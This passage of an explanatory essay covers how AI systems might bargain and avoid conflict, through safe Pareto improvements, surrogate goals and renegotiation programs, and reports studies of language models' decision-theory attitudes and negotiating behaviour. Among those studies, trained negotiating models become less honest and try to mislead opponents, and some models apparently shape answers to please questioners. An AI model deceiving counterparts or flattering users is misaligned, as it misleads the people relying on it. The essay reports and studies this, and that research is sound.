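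The parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can change the instructions. They tell the commissions to send their leaders without armies, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table gives Aliceland's result first.

| What the commissions do | Value with armies | Value the commissions are told to use without armies | True value without armies |
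|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice under either set of instructions, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament's new instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones, since otherwise one country could raise an army and invade.

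The formal definition compares the results of two games. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the representatives play under the new instructions. Let Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) be the outcomes of these games, and let *u* give the value of an outcome to each of the original players. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. It is a strict SPI if there is also some chance that at least one player does better.

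Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the parliaments can tell that the new instructions are an improvement without estimating how likely a war is. This is useful for civilizations, which may be unable to agree on that estimate.

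### Diverting threats to something harmless

One kind of SPI protects a party against threats. In an earlier example, A threatened to destroy 50 of B's units unless B handed over 20, and carrying out the threat cost A 10. If B is as likely to pay as to refuse, A gains an average of 5 from the threat, and B loses

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35.

Now suppose B hands control to a successor that has all of B's goals and one more, which is a hatred of green asteroids. The successor would give up as much to stop A from painting a certain group of asteroids green as it would to save 50 units. Painting them would cost A only 9. If the successor is exactly as likely to pay as B was, A does slightly better by threatening to paint the asteroids, since this brings in

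0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5.

Green asteroids don't harm B's old goals. B's only loss is the 20 units that its successor hands over half the time, so it loses 10 units on average instead of 35.

The hatred of green asteroids is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. An agent can get the benefit without changing its overall goals if it adopts a policy of responding to threats involving green asteroids as it would to equally credible threats against what it really cares about.

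If A suspects that B's new goal is a pretense, it may still threaten B's 50 units. But *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that the successor still has the old goals and will respond to that threat much as B would have, so B is no worse off than before.

It is harder to choose a surrogate that threateners will target without encouraging more threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) considers threateners who know better than their targets how much they would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, for instance because other parties might retaliate. If some threateners would lose a lot by painting asteroids, they will go on threatening B's 50 units. B could choose a surrogate that every threatener could attack with little loss, but this would attract more threats. If A loses 10 by carrying out a threat, threats are profitable only when more than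 a third of targets give in. If A loses 2, the threshold falls to about 9%.

### Honoring the result of a simulated war

Two sides that are about to fight could instead simulate the war and divide the prize according to the result. In the dispute over 100 units, each side would then expect 50 units instead of 30, because neither side suffers the losses of a war.

This is acceptable to the two optimists who turned down an equal split. If both keep their demand of 60 and still think there is an 80% chance that the other will ask for 40, each now expects

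0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58,

compared with 54 before. They don't have to agree about which of them is likely to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 research agenda on SPIs, mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with counting coup, in which warriors of the North American plains won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

But a simulated war is safe only if both sides still make the demands they would have made without it. If A would win nine times in ten, a real war is worth 70 to A and −10 to B. Suppose A would ordinarily demand 80 to avoid the losses of fighting, and B would accept the remaining 20. A simulated war would give A 90 on average, so A no longer has any reason to settle for 80. If A raises its demand, B gets about 10 instead of 20 and would have been better off refusing to simulate wars.

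### Removing the doomsday device

Civilizations can also write the fallback into the programs that bargain for them. A renegotiation program follows its owner's original strategy unless the other side also uses a renegotiation program and the original strategies lead to conflict. In that case, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both sides than the conflict, and if the proposals match, both programs carry out that outcome.

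In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A's program demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Suppose each side instead submits a renegotiation program with the same demand. The exchange then goes as follows.

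1. Each program confirms that the other is a renegotiation program. If it weren't, A's program would still demand 50%, and B's would still demand 80% and trigger the device if A refused.
2. A's program demands 50% and B's demands 80%, as before.
3. Because the demands are incompatible, each program proposes that both sides try to take over by other means, without any doomsday devices.
4. The proposals match, so both sides try to take over and nobody triggers the device.

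This is still a conflict, and one side may lose everything. But both sides prefer it to certain destruction, and neither had to lower its demand to get it. If B's threat would have frightened a more timid opponent into accepting 20%, it still can, as long as that opponent doesn't use a renegotiation program.

### When each side prefers to renegotiate

If A proposes a simulated war and B proposes a coin toss, their programs don't match and the original conflict goes ahead. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the results it would accept in place of the conflict. The list can depend on the other side's program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks a result that is on both lists. It never picks one that is worse for both sides than another result on both lists.

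In the 60/40 game, a side that gives in completely gets 40, the least it can get from any deal that wastes nothing. So if A is selfish, it can add to its list every result that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. If B does the same with the roles reversed, the lists overlap at 40 each, and a clash leaves each side 10 units better off than a war would.

A has little to lose by adding these results. If B's list also contains one of them, A gets at least 40 instead of 30, and otherwise nothing changes. B has no reason to punish A for the longer list, because none of the new results gives B more than it could have got by giving in. Listing an equal split as well would be riskier for A, because B might then drop the results A likes best from its own list and hold out for 50.

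A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any program that might leave a player with less than it would get from its least favorite efficient deal has an extended version that the player likes at least as well. If all players use the extended versions, each gets at least as much as it would from its least favorite efficient deal. The two AI assistants who failed to arrange a meeting would then meet in the third slot.

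The theorem requires the following abilities and beliefs:

- The players know what every outcome is worth to each of them.
- They can make credible commitments that depend on each other's programs, and can read those programs exactly.
- They choose their programs independently. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains in its summary of the result, each player must either regard its own choice as almost no evidence about the others' choices or ignore that evidence.
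- Each player is certain that the others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these particular results to its list.
- A player who is indifferent between a shorter list and a longer one chooses the longer one.

The guarantee is strongest when conflict would be ruinous. If A and B can divide the 100 units in any way, the worst efficient deal for either of them is nothing. A war worth 30 to each is better than that, so the theorem doesn't prevent it. If war would be worth −100 to each, the theorem guarantees each at least 0. It rules out mutual destruction when both sides would rather surrender, but it allows war when either side would rather fight than surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions, because some players have beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

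### Choosing among rival improvements

The choice between SPIs can itself become a bargaining problem. A stronger civilization may insist on a lottery that reflects its chance of winning a war, while a weaker one will accept only a fair coin. If both hold out, they won't adopt either SPI, and a failed negotiation will be as destructive as before.

The lists solve part of this problem, since two sides that disagree about everything else can still overlap at the guaranteed minimum. But they also need to share the rule that picks a result from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is easier than agreeing on a division, because each side can adjust its list to get the same results under any rule, so neither has much reason to prefer one rule to another. The choice is more like choosing a common programming language, but civilizations that have never communicated share neither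 a language nor a rule.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often this difficulty arises. They generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player, and looked for SPIs based on token games. In a token game, the players make symbolic moves after agreeing what they will actually do for each combination of moves.

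Such SPIs existed in 9% of the games. When the players could also promise each other payments, the figure rose to 46%, but in most of the additional games only one player could gain. The share of games in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs rose from about 3% to 8%. Random games may not resemble disputes between civilizations, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real bargainers would succeed.

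### Bolder demands

A simulated war can make high demands even more tempting than Yudkowsky's procedure does. In the 60/40 game, suppose the simulation gives each side 50 after a clash. If the other side asks for 40, asking for 60 gets 60 and asking for 40 gets 50. If the other side asks for 60, asking for 60 gets 50 and asking for 40 gets 40. The higher demand is therefore better in both cases. Two sides that honor simulations would still waste nothing, but if A gets used to asking for 60 and then meets a civilization that doesn't accept simulations, it may end up in a real war.

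The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that A could meet to reassure others. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, A makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that always asks for 60, but would have asked for 50 if it had expected no SPI, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition bargainers would insist on.

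The same worry applies to the 2024 theorem. If a clash in the 60/40 game gives each side 40 instead of 30, B can ask for 60 without risk, since it would get at least 40 either way. The Center acknowledges that the published program offers the fallback too freely, which invites this exploitation. It proposes that A offer the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder because of it. B then has no reason to raise its demand, because it would lose the fallback. The Center thinks this fix is straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works. It also notes that B might judge A by a rough indicator, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does.

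Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a different remedy, which keeps failure just as bad for the bargainers but prevents any waste. Suppose A and B agree that if both ask for 60, they won't fight; instead, each will keep 30 units, and the other 40 will go to whoever holds a certain contract. Before they bargain, they sell the contract to an outsider. If the outsider thinks there is a one-in-four chance that both will ask for 60, the contract is worth 10 units, so A and B can get 5 each for it.

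A clash still leaves each side with only 30 of the disputed units, so neither has a new reason to ask for more. The two sides must sell the contract before making any other commitments, since otherwise they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. Two civilizations meeting in deep space might have no outsider to sell to. But if there were two separate disputes, each pair of rivals could give its contract to the other pair.

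### Checking what would have happened

As with Yudkowsky's procedure, B has to verify what A would have demanded without the SPI. The 2024 theorem assumes that B can work this out exactly by reading A's program, which may be unrealistic if the program is as complicated as a superintelligence.

Surrogate goals might make this easier. If A gives its successor a surrogate goal and hands over all further decisions, B may need to verify only the new goal and the transfer of control. The successor would have its own reason to avoid reckless demands, because it would hate what happens if the talks fail. The Center hasn't yet shown that this is enough.

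Token games reduce the need for each side to inspect the other's inner workings. The players rely on commitments that they can verify afterwards, as the subtitle of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* emphasizes. Once both have revealed their symbolic moves, each can see whether the other does what it promised for that combination of moves. But the improvement is safe only if they make the same choices in the token game as they would have made in the original game. Nobody can observe this directly, because they never play the original game.

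### Better than what?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than the default, but the parties could have other options. Aliceland and Bobbesia both do at least as well with leaders as they would if their commissions played the original game. But Bobbesia could order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Aliceland's commission sees the order, it will hold back to avoid a war, and Bobbesia will get 2. Bobbesia may prefer this to the new instructions, under which it could get 2, 1 or nothing.

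The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two replies. One is to look for changes that improve on every strategy the parties might have used, including stubborn ones. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this. If Bobbesia intends to demand the desert unconditionally, it can put that demand into a renegotiation program, which will change the outcome only if Aliceland unexpectedly refuses to yield.

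Oesterheld himself suggests separating the decisions, so that a party first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers whether to make other commitments. It can still choose to be stubborn afterwards, so the surrogate goal doesn't have to compete with stubbornness. This depends on the order of the decisions. If A commits to its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb any threats, it has little reason to be cautious.

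### Keeping the option open

The Center expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An AI or its overseers might hastily make a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or act in a way that gives others less reason to agree to an SPI. Developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without making an exception for surrogate goals. A war could also start before anyone has put an SPI in place. The Center adds that AIs may become much more capable in general without becoming careful thinkers about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

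If the Center is right, a qualified form of the convergence claim is plausible. Nearly every AI that wants resources would benefit from losing less when negotiations fail, whatever it wants the resources for. Two AIs can agree to simulate their wars even if one follows Nash's standard of fairness and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Superintelligences that keep this option open could therefore become similar in how little they lose when talks fail, though not necessarily in what they demand or what they get.

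For civilizations that have never met, the main obstacle may be recognizing each other's offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can tell whether another program follows the right template, but two civilizations could invent quite different templates for the same idea. However, each has plenty of time before contact to prepare for unfamiliar templates and write a fallback into its commitments. In an earlier example, A built an irrevocable machine to fight anyone who offered it less than 65 units. If A had included a clause letting the machine accept a simulated war instead, A could have demanded just as much without destroying anything. A can't add that clause once the machine is running, even if A later becomes wiser.

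## Do more capable AI models bargain better, and more alike?

Nobody has watched two superintelligences negotiate, so both sides of the argument rest mostly on theory. Today's AI models provide some evidence, because researchers can compare strong models with weak ones and retrain a model to see what changes. More capable models might bargain better, and they might also come to agree about decision theory. Different training might instead make them less alike. Two models could both become better bargainers while still disagreeing about decision theory.

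### What models understand and what they prefer

Much of the evidence comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory that Oesterheld and colleagues first published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its copies, will do.

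Of these questions, 407 test understanding and have right answers. For example, a model may have to work out what CDT recommends in some situation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, gives another example, in which a woman is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and could buy a sleep mask first. The mask might matter because not seeing the money could change what she takes, and so what the predictor puts in the boxes. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers record whether each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

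*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, gets 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. Two models that each score 98% must give the same answer to at least 96% of these questions, so the best models have nearly converged on them. But each of these questions has a right answer that a model can find by thinking harder, and there is no such answer to how much to demand from a stranger, so the attitude questions are a better test of whether models would choose alike.

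Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores also tended to agree more with EDT and less with CDT. When the researchers compared questions about the same scenario, a model's overall score helped to predict its attitude even after accounting for how well it understood that scenario. This suggests that the trend isn't just a result of all models leaning towards EDT and the more capable ones being better at working out which answer EDT supports.

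Anthropic reproduced the pattern with its newer models in the system card (a report on safety and capabilities) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Accuracy and agreement with EDT both rose when a model used more computing power to answer. But the strength of the pattern varies by company. DTBench's developers calculated a correlation between capability and rejecting CDT of 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. So capability is probably not the only cause, and each company's choice of training data may be another.

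### Reasoning or shared reading?

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct, though Fable's answers often favored a wider family of similar theories.

Specialists in decision theory tend to favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while FDT recommends taking one, so the models can't simply be repeating what most experts think. They may have found a better answer by reasoning, or they may have picked it up from LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss FDT. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, about nine times as many favored taking one box as favored taking both.

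Anthropic found that a model agrees more with EDT when it thinks for longer. This is some evidence that reasoning contributes to the agreement, because what the model has read stays the same however long it thinks. But longer thinking also gives the model more time to recall what it has read and to infer what answer the questioner wants.

In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 both reasoned about a decision problem and recalled a published answer to it. In the problem, a perfect predictor demands $100 million in a letter about a possible scandal that would cost the recipient $150 million. It sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal and the recipient won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Causal and functional decision theory recommend refusing, because paying can't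 prevent a scandal. Mythos 5 worked through these arguments and refused. It also recognized the problem from a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, remembered that they had argued for refusing, and concluded that refusing was the expected answer.

Still, Mythos 5 fairly consistently chose the answer it thought FDT recommended. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those. This suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may be a trend towards FDT, which DTBench doesn't measure separately. But 12 transcripts is a small sample, and no human expert had checked what FDT recommends on these questions.

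The wording of a question can also change the answer. One reader of the Kimi study suggested that people who ask about FDT are usually fans of it, and that models give answers likely to please them. In an informal test another researcher described online, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that the major language models all took one box in Newcomb's problem, and lists their training data as a possible cause. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that some models gave reasons resembling functional decision theory while others explicitly preferred evidential decision theory, and warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. These differences would matter in a conflict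 whenever the two theories recommend different responses to a threat.

The 200 identical answers are weaker evidence of convergent reasoning than they seem, because they come from only two models, which probably learned from much of the same text. It would be stronger evidence if a capable model reached FDT after its developers had removed everything about decision theory from its training data.

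### Training a model to prefer CDT

The Kimi study shows that training can also push a model's attitudes the other way. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scores well. They wrote 32 scenarios in which the model plays a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. In one, two vendors at a fair each choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. Each gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Some other scenarios gave 10 points instead of 2 to a player who defected alone.

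None of the scenarios used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. Early in training, it held because it reasoned that the other vendor would make the same choice, giving both of them a point. By the end, it slashed because it reasoned that slashing would earn more points whatever the other vendor did.

The grading rule explains the change. At each step, Kimi answered each scenario 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged those that fell below it. Suppose 90% of the answers in a large group are to hold. An answer that holds earns

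0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

and an answer that slashes earns

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

The group's average is 0.9, so training makes slashing more likely and holding less likely. Slashing beats holding by 1 point no matter how many of the other answers hold, so training keeps making slashing more likely until every answer is to slash and the average has fallen to 0.

The rule compares answers while treating the rest of the group as fixed, just as a CDT agent treats its copy's choice as fixed. One reader said that training that lowers the model's own score is a catastrophic failure. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning should do this, because the trained model would still score better than the original against any fixed opponent. Bell and colleagues had proved in 2021 that some learning agents in such situations can settle only on behavior typical of CDT.

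Kimi's answers to abstract questions also changed, which was less predictable. In a test with 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely after training to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only and 2 moved the other way, a net shift on about 32% of the questions where Kimi had originally given the EDT-only answer. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the shift wasn't simply due to confusion about what the theories recommend.

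But Kimi expressed the new attitude only in response to some questions. In 20 attempts before training, it never called cooperating with a copy irrational, and afterwards it did so 18 times. When the researchers asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. It seems to have learned a habit that some questions trigger, rather than adopting CDT as a general principle.

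Slashing isn't necessarily a mistake here, even under EDT. The two copies have the same probability of holding, but each makes its choice separately, like two identical weighted coins. If a copy already knows how the coins are weighted, its own choice tells it nothing more about the other's, so EDT recommends slashing. Suppose instead that it considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it holds, it should expect the other copy to hold with probability 2/3, and if it slashes, with probability 1/3. Holding is then worth

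2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3,

and slashing is worth

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3.

So EDT still recommends slashing, and several readers thought FDT should too in this setup. Two superintelligences that ran the same code but made some choices at random would have the same difficulty.

The researchers stress that they chose a simple setup to make the effect easy to observe. Companies are unlikely to train their products on prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and more realistic training may push towards CDT much less strongly. A company could also reward copies for their combined score. Two vendors together earn 2 points if both hold, 1 if only one holds and 0 if neither does, so this rule would favor holding. How a company divides credit among its AIs could therefore affect which decision theory they favor, even if nobody there has thought about decision theory.

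### Buyers, sellers and colored chips

A model that answers questions about decision theory well may still bargain badly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer had a higher maximum price, which left room for a deal. If the seller would accept $1 and the buyer would pay $2, for instance, Nash's solution is a price of $1.50. For up to six rounds, each side sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

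The researchers ran 320 negotiations with each of five models and varied whether each side knew the other's limit. The models almost always reached a deal. The table shows how they divided the gains from trade.

| Model | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
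| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 35% |

When both sides were informed, the models split the gains fairly evenly. Game theory predicts that when only one side is informed, it will get most of the gains, but with every model the informed side got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made an ambitious demand and the informed side conceded. The informed side also tried to mislead its opponent, but this didn't get it a better price. The uninformed side wasn't bound by its demand, so a better negotiator on the informed side could have held out for more.

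More capable models didn't clearly bargain better. GPT-5.5 ended up closer to an even split than the older GPT-5.2 in two of the four information conditions and further from one in the other two. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the most successful informed sellers. But each model negotiated only with copies of itself, so its average share of the gains was bound to be about half, regardless of its skill. To find out whether stronger models win better terms from weaker ones, researchers would have to pair them with each other.

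Training did make a model a tougher negotiator. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward another small model, Qwen3-8B, for its share of the gains. When they trained only the buyer, it pushed the price down by about 45% of the gap between the two sides' limits. When they trained only the seller, one version got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained sellers also became less honest.

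The researchers then trained one model to play both roles against itself, so both sides had the same training and the same skill. After training, the price moved in the seller's favor and the two sides reached fewer deals. When at least one side lacked information, they lost up to 14% of the available gains compared with the untrained model.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs designed for bargaining in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip was worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both would gain if the first traded it to the second for a green chip. Each player proposed three trades,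 and the other two could accept or refuse.

The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated it from the same starting positions with two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents estimated the other players' values, updated the estimates after every response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit. They achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, the language models achieved up to 62% and the people 59%.

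The totals were similar, but the players bargained differently. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave its partners a lot, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often, and the Bayesian agents made selfish offers that other Bayesian agents often refused. Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player in one game. A Bayesian agent assumes that others will accept any trade that profits them, so it might do much worse against people who refuse unfair offers. Each style could succeed among players who share it but fail against others, and the same could be true of civilizations that learned to bargain with different partners.

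Differences between models don't have to cause conflict if each can predict the other. The models that Araujo and Uhlig tested in the ultimatum game divided the money differently, but their behavior was predictable given the size of the stakes and whether the players were humans or AIs. A superintelligence that knew this much about a rival could adjust its demand, as long as neither side had already committed itself.

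People's instructions can also make their AIs bargain differently. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Delegating to AI didn't remove the differences between the people, and may have amplified them.

### How much carries over to superintelligences?

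The agents in the haggling and chip-trading experiments couldn't read each other's code, bind themselves to a demand or rewrite themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence about commitment races, or about how often agents with better verification tools would fight. They are better evidence of what training does to an AI before it has those tools.

Kimi could not choose whether to keep its new attitude. A superintelligence could trace its preference for CDT back to a grading rule and ask whether that was a good reason for it. One reader of the Kimi study wondered whether the trained model would reject the change if someone explained it. If so, early training might not matter much in the long run. But an AI that had thoroughly adopted CDT would judge the change by CDT's standards, and might adopt Son-of-CDT rather than return to its earlier view. Kimi's attitude was much less settled,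 since it still favored EDT on about two-thirds of the questions where it had favored EDT before training.

Agreement between today's models is also weaker evidence about civilizations than disagreement is. The models learn from the writings of one species, and their developers use similar methods and read each other's research. Two civilizations from different stars would share none of this. If models with so much in common still divide the same sum differently, a common background isn't enough to make bargainers alike. But the models might disagree only because they are still poor bargainers, in which case their differences should shrink as they improve. Testing this would require pairing models of different strengths and origins and checking whether stronger pairs make compatible demands more often.

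## Does alignment affect conflict only through values?

Even if stronger AIs make compatible demands more often, and every superintelligence ends up bargaining about equally well, two of them could still fight if one or both wanted the wrong things. Proponents of the convergence claim accept this. The remaining questions are how much values affect conflict when both sides bargain well, and whether alignment also affects conflict other than through values.

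### How spite shrinks the bargaining range

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. In a simple version, the agent values any result at its own share minus *s* times the other side's share, so a higher *s* means a more spiteful agent.

In the original example, a war over 100 units costs each side 20 and leaves it with 30 on average, so a spiteful A values war at 30 − 30*s*. A deal that gives A *x* units leaves 100 − *x* for B, and A values it at *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). A therefore prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than

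(30 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*).

The table shows what happens when both sides are equally spiteful. The last column is about the 60/40 game.

| Spite (*s*) | Bargaining range for A's share | A asks for 60 if the chance that B asks for 40 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30–70 | above 50% |
| 0.2 | 37–63 | above 25% |
| 0.5 | 43–57 | anything at all |
| 1 | 50 only | anything at all |

When *s* is 0.5, war is worth 15 to A, while a split that gives A 40 and B 60 is worth only 10. A would rather fight than accept that split, so it asks for 60 whatever it expects B to do. B does the same, and they go to war, although an equal split would have been worth 25 to each. Skilled bargainers can still avoid war, for instance by using programs that read each other.

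When *s* is 1, A is as pleased by B's loss of 20 units in a war as it is hurt by its own loss, and the same is true of B. The two effects cancel out, so both sides are indifferent between fighting and splitting the region equally. If both are more spiteful than this, each insists on more than half, and they cannot reach a deal however skilled they are at bargaining.

Spite can get one side a better deal when the other side isn't spiteful. If A's *s* is 1 and B's is 0, the range runs from 50 to 70, so A gets at least half in every possible deal. In the most extreme case, A cares only about keeping B's share down. War would leave B with 30, so A refuses any deal that gives B more, and B refuses any deal that gives it less.

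Clifton thinks agents who see no downside to war are unlikely. But he treats spite as a matter of degree, and even mild spite leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to war. This makes hidden information, broken promises and incompatible demands more dangerous. Unforgiving agents, like those who see no downside to war, are an extreme case.

### Risk and the value of more resources

Attitudes to risk also change the range. Suppose A and B each own 20 units and would use them up in a war. The winner would end with 100 units and the loser with nothing. If they make a deal, each keeps its 20 units and adds its share of the region.

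An AI that is indifferent to risk values this war as much as a guaranteed 50 units, so it accepts any share above 30, as before. An AI that values its resources by their square root is more cautious. War is worth

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

to it, the same as a guaranteed 25 units, so it accepts any share above 5. If both sides are like this, the range runs from 5 to 95.

An AI that values resources at the square of their amount is risk-seeking. War is worth 0.5 × 100² = 5,000 to it, the same as a guaranteed 71 units or so, and it won't accept a share below about 51. Two such AIs can't both get that much, so they would fight rather than divide the region.

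But they could toss a coin for the whole region. The winner would then have 120 units and the loser 20, which each side values beforehand at

0.5 × 120² + 0.5 × 20² = 7,400.

This is much better than war for both of them, as long as the loser has to honor the result. Skilled bargainers can therefore make peace even if they love risk, but not if both are spiteful enough.

*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, an essay on how people might influence AIs they can't control, discusses these attitudes under the term "fussiness", roughly how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy. Theorists usually model caution about risk and caring less about resources the more one has as the same thing, but the essay suggests separating them. It also mentions whether an agent has something to lose. An AI that can do everything it wants with ten galaxies has little reason to risk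 them for an eleventh, but it might as well fight if it had nothing.

Alignment doesn't determine which of these an AI will resemble. Most people would not bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it. But some human moral theories hold that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, and an AI that followed one of those would still want another galaxy no matter how many it already had.

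### Which way does alignment push?

An AI that wants what a social species wants might value fairness or others' welfare for its own sake. In the formula for spite, concern for the other side is a negative *s*. If each side values a unit for the other side a quarter as much as a unit for itself, *s* is −0.25, and the bargaining range widens from 30–70 to about 17–83.

This assumes that each side sees some good in what the other will do with its share. An AI that cares about happy people may also care about happy aliens, but it has no reason to care whether another AI counts more grains of sand. Concern for others should therefore help most when both civilizations' AIs are aligned with kind makers.

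Some human values are also dangerous. Macé and colleagues describe a general wish to harm others as rare in humans, but a wish to punish wrongdoers as ubiquitous. Punishing someone you will meet again makes sense because it discourages them from wronging you again. But Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found evidence that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that don't deter. Some belief systems have even condemned sinners to eternal torment. An AI that learned its values from humans could keep fighting long after it served any purpose.

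People are also often crueler to outsiders. Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, writes that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to lead to atrocities and genocide than wars between similar ones. Aliens would differ from us more than any enemy humans have fought.

A civilization can also start a war without being selfish or vengeful. If it wants the galaxy to contain as many happy lives as possible, and believes it could support more of them on its neighbor's planets than the neighbor does, it may see conquest as a duty.

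Moral conviction can also make a civilization rigid about how to divide things. Suppose A has nine times as many people as B. If every person has an equal claim, A gets 90 of the 100 units, but if each civilization has an equal claim, A gets 50. Bostrom lists several such schemes and argues that humans shouldn't pick the one they find fairest and insist on it regardless of the consequences. He would rather they build an AI that respects the norms of any wider community of civilizations and perhaps helps end other civilizations' wars. An AI that saw 90 units as A's just share might refuse to give up any of them to avoid a war, even where an AI that only wanted resources might agree to.

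Kind values also give others more ways to threaten an AI. The essay on fussiness points out that distant agents can do little to frustrate an AI that cares only about what happens to itself, though they also have little to offer it. But if an AI cares about every being in the universe, a rival can threaten to create suffering beings in the rival's own territory, where the AI can't protect them.

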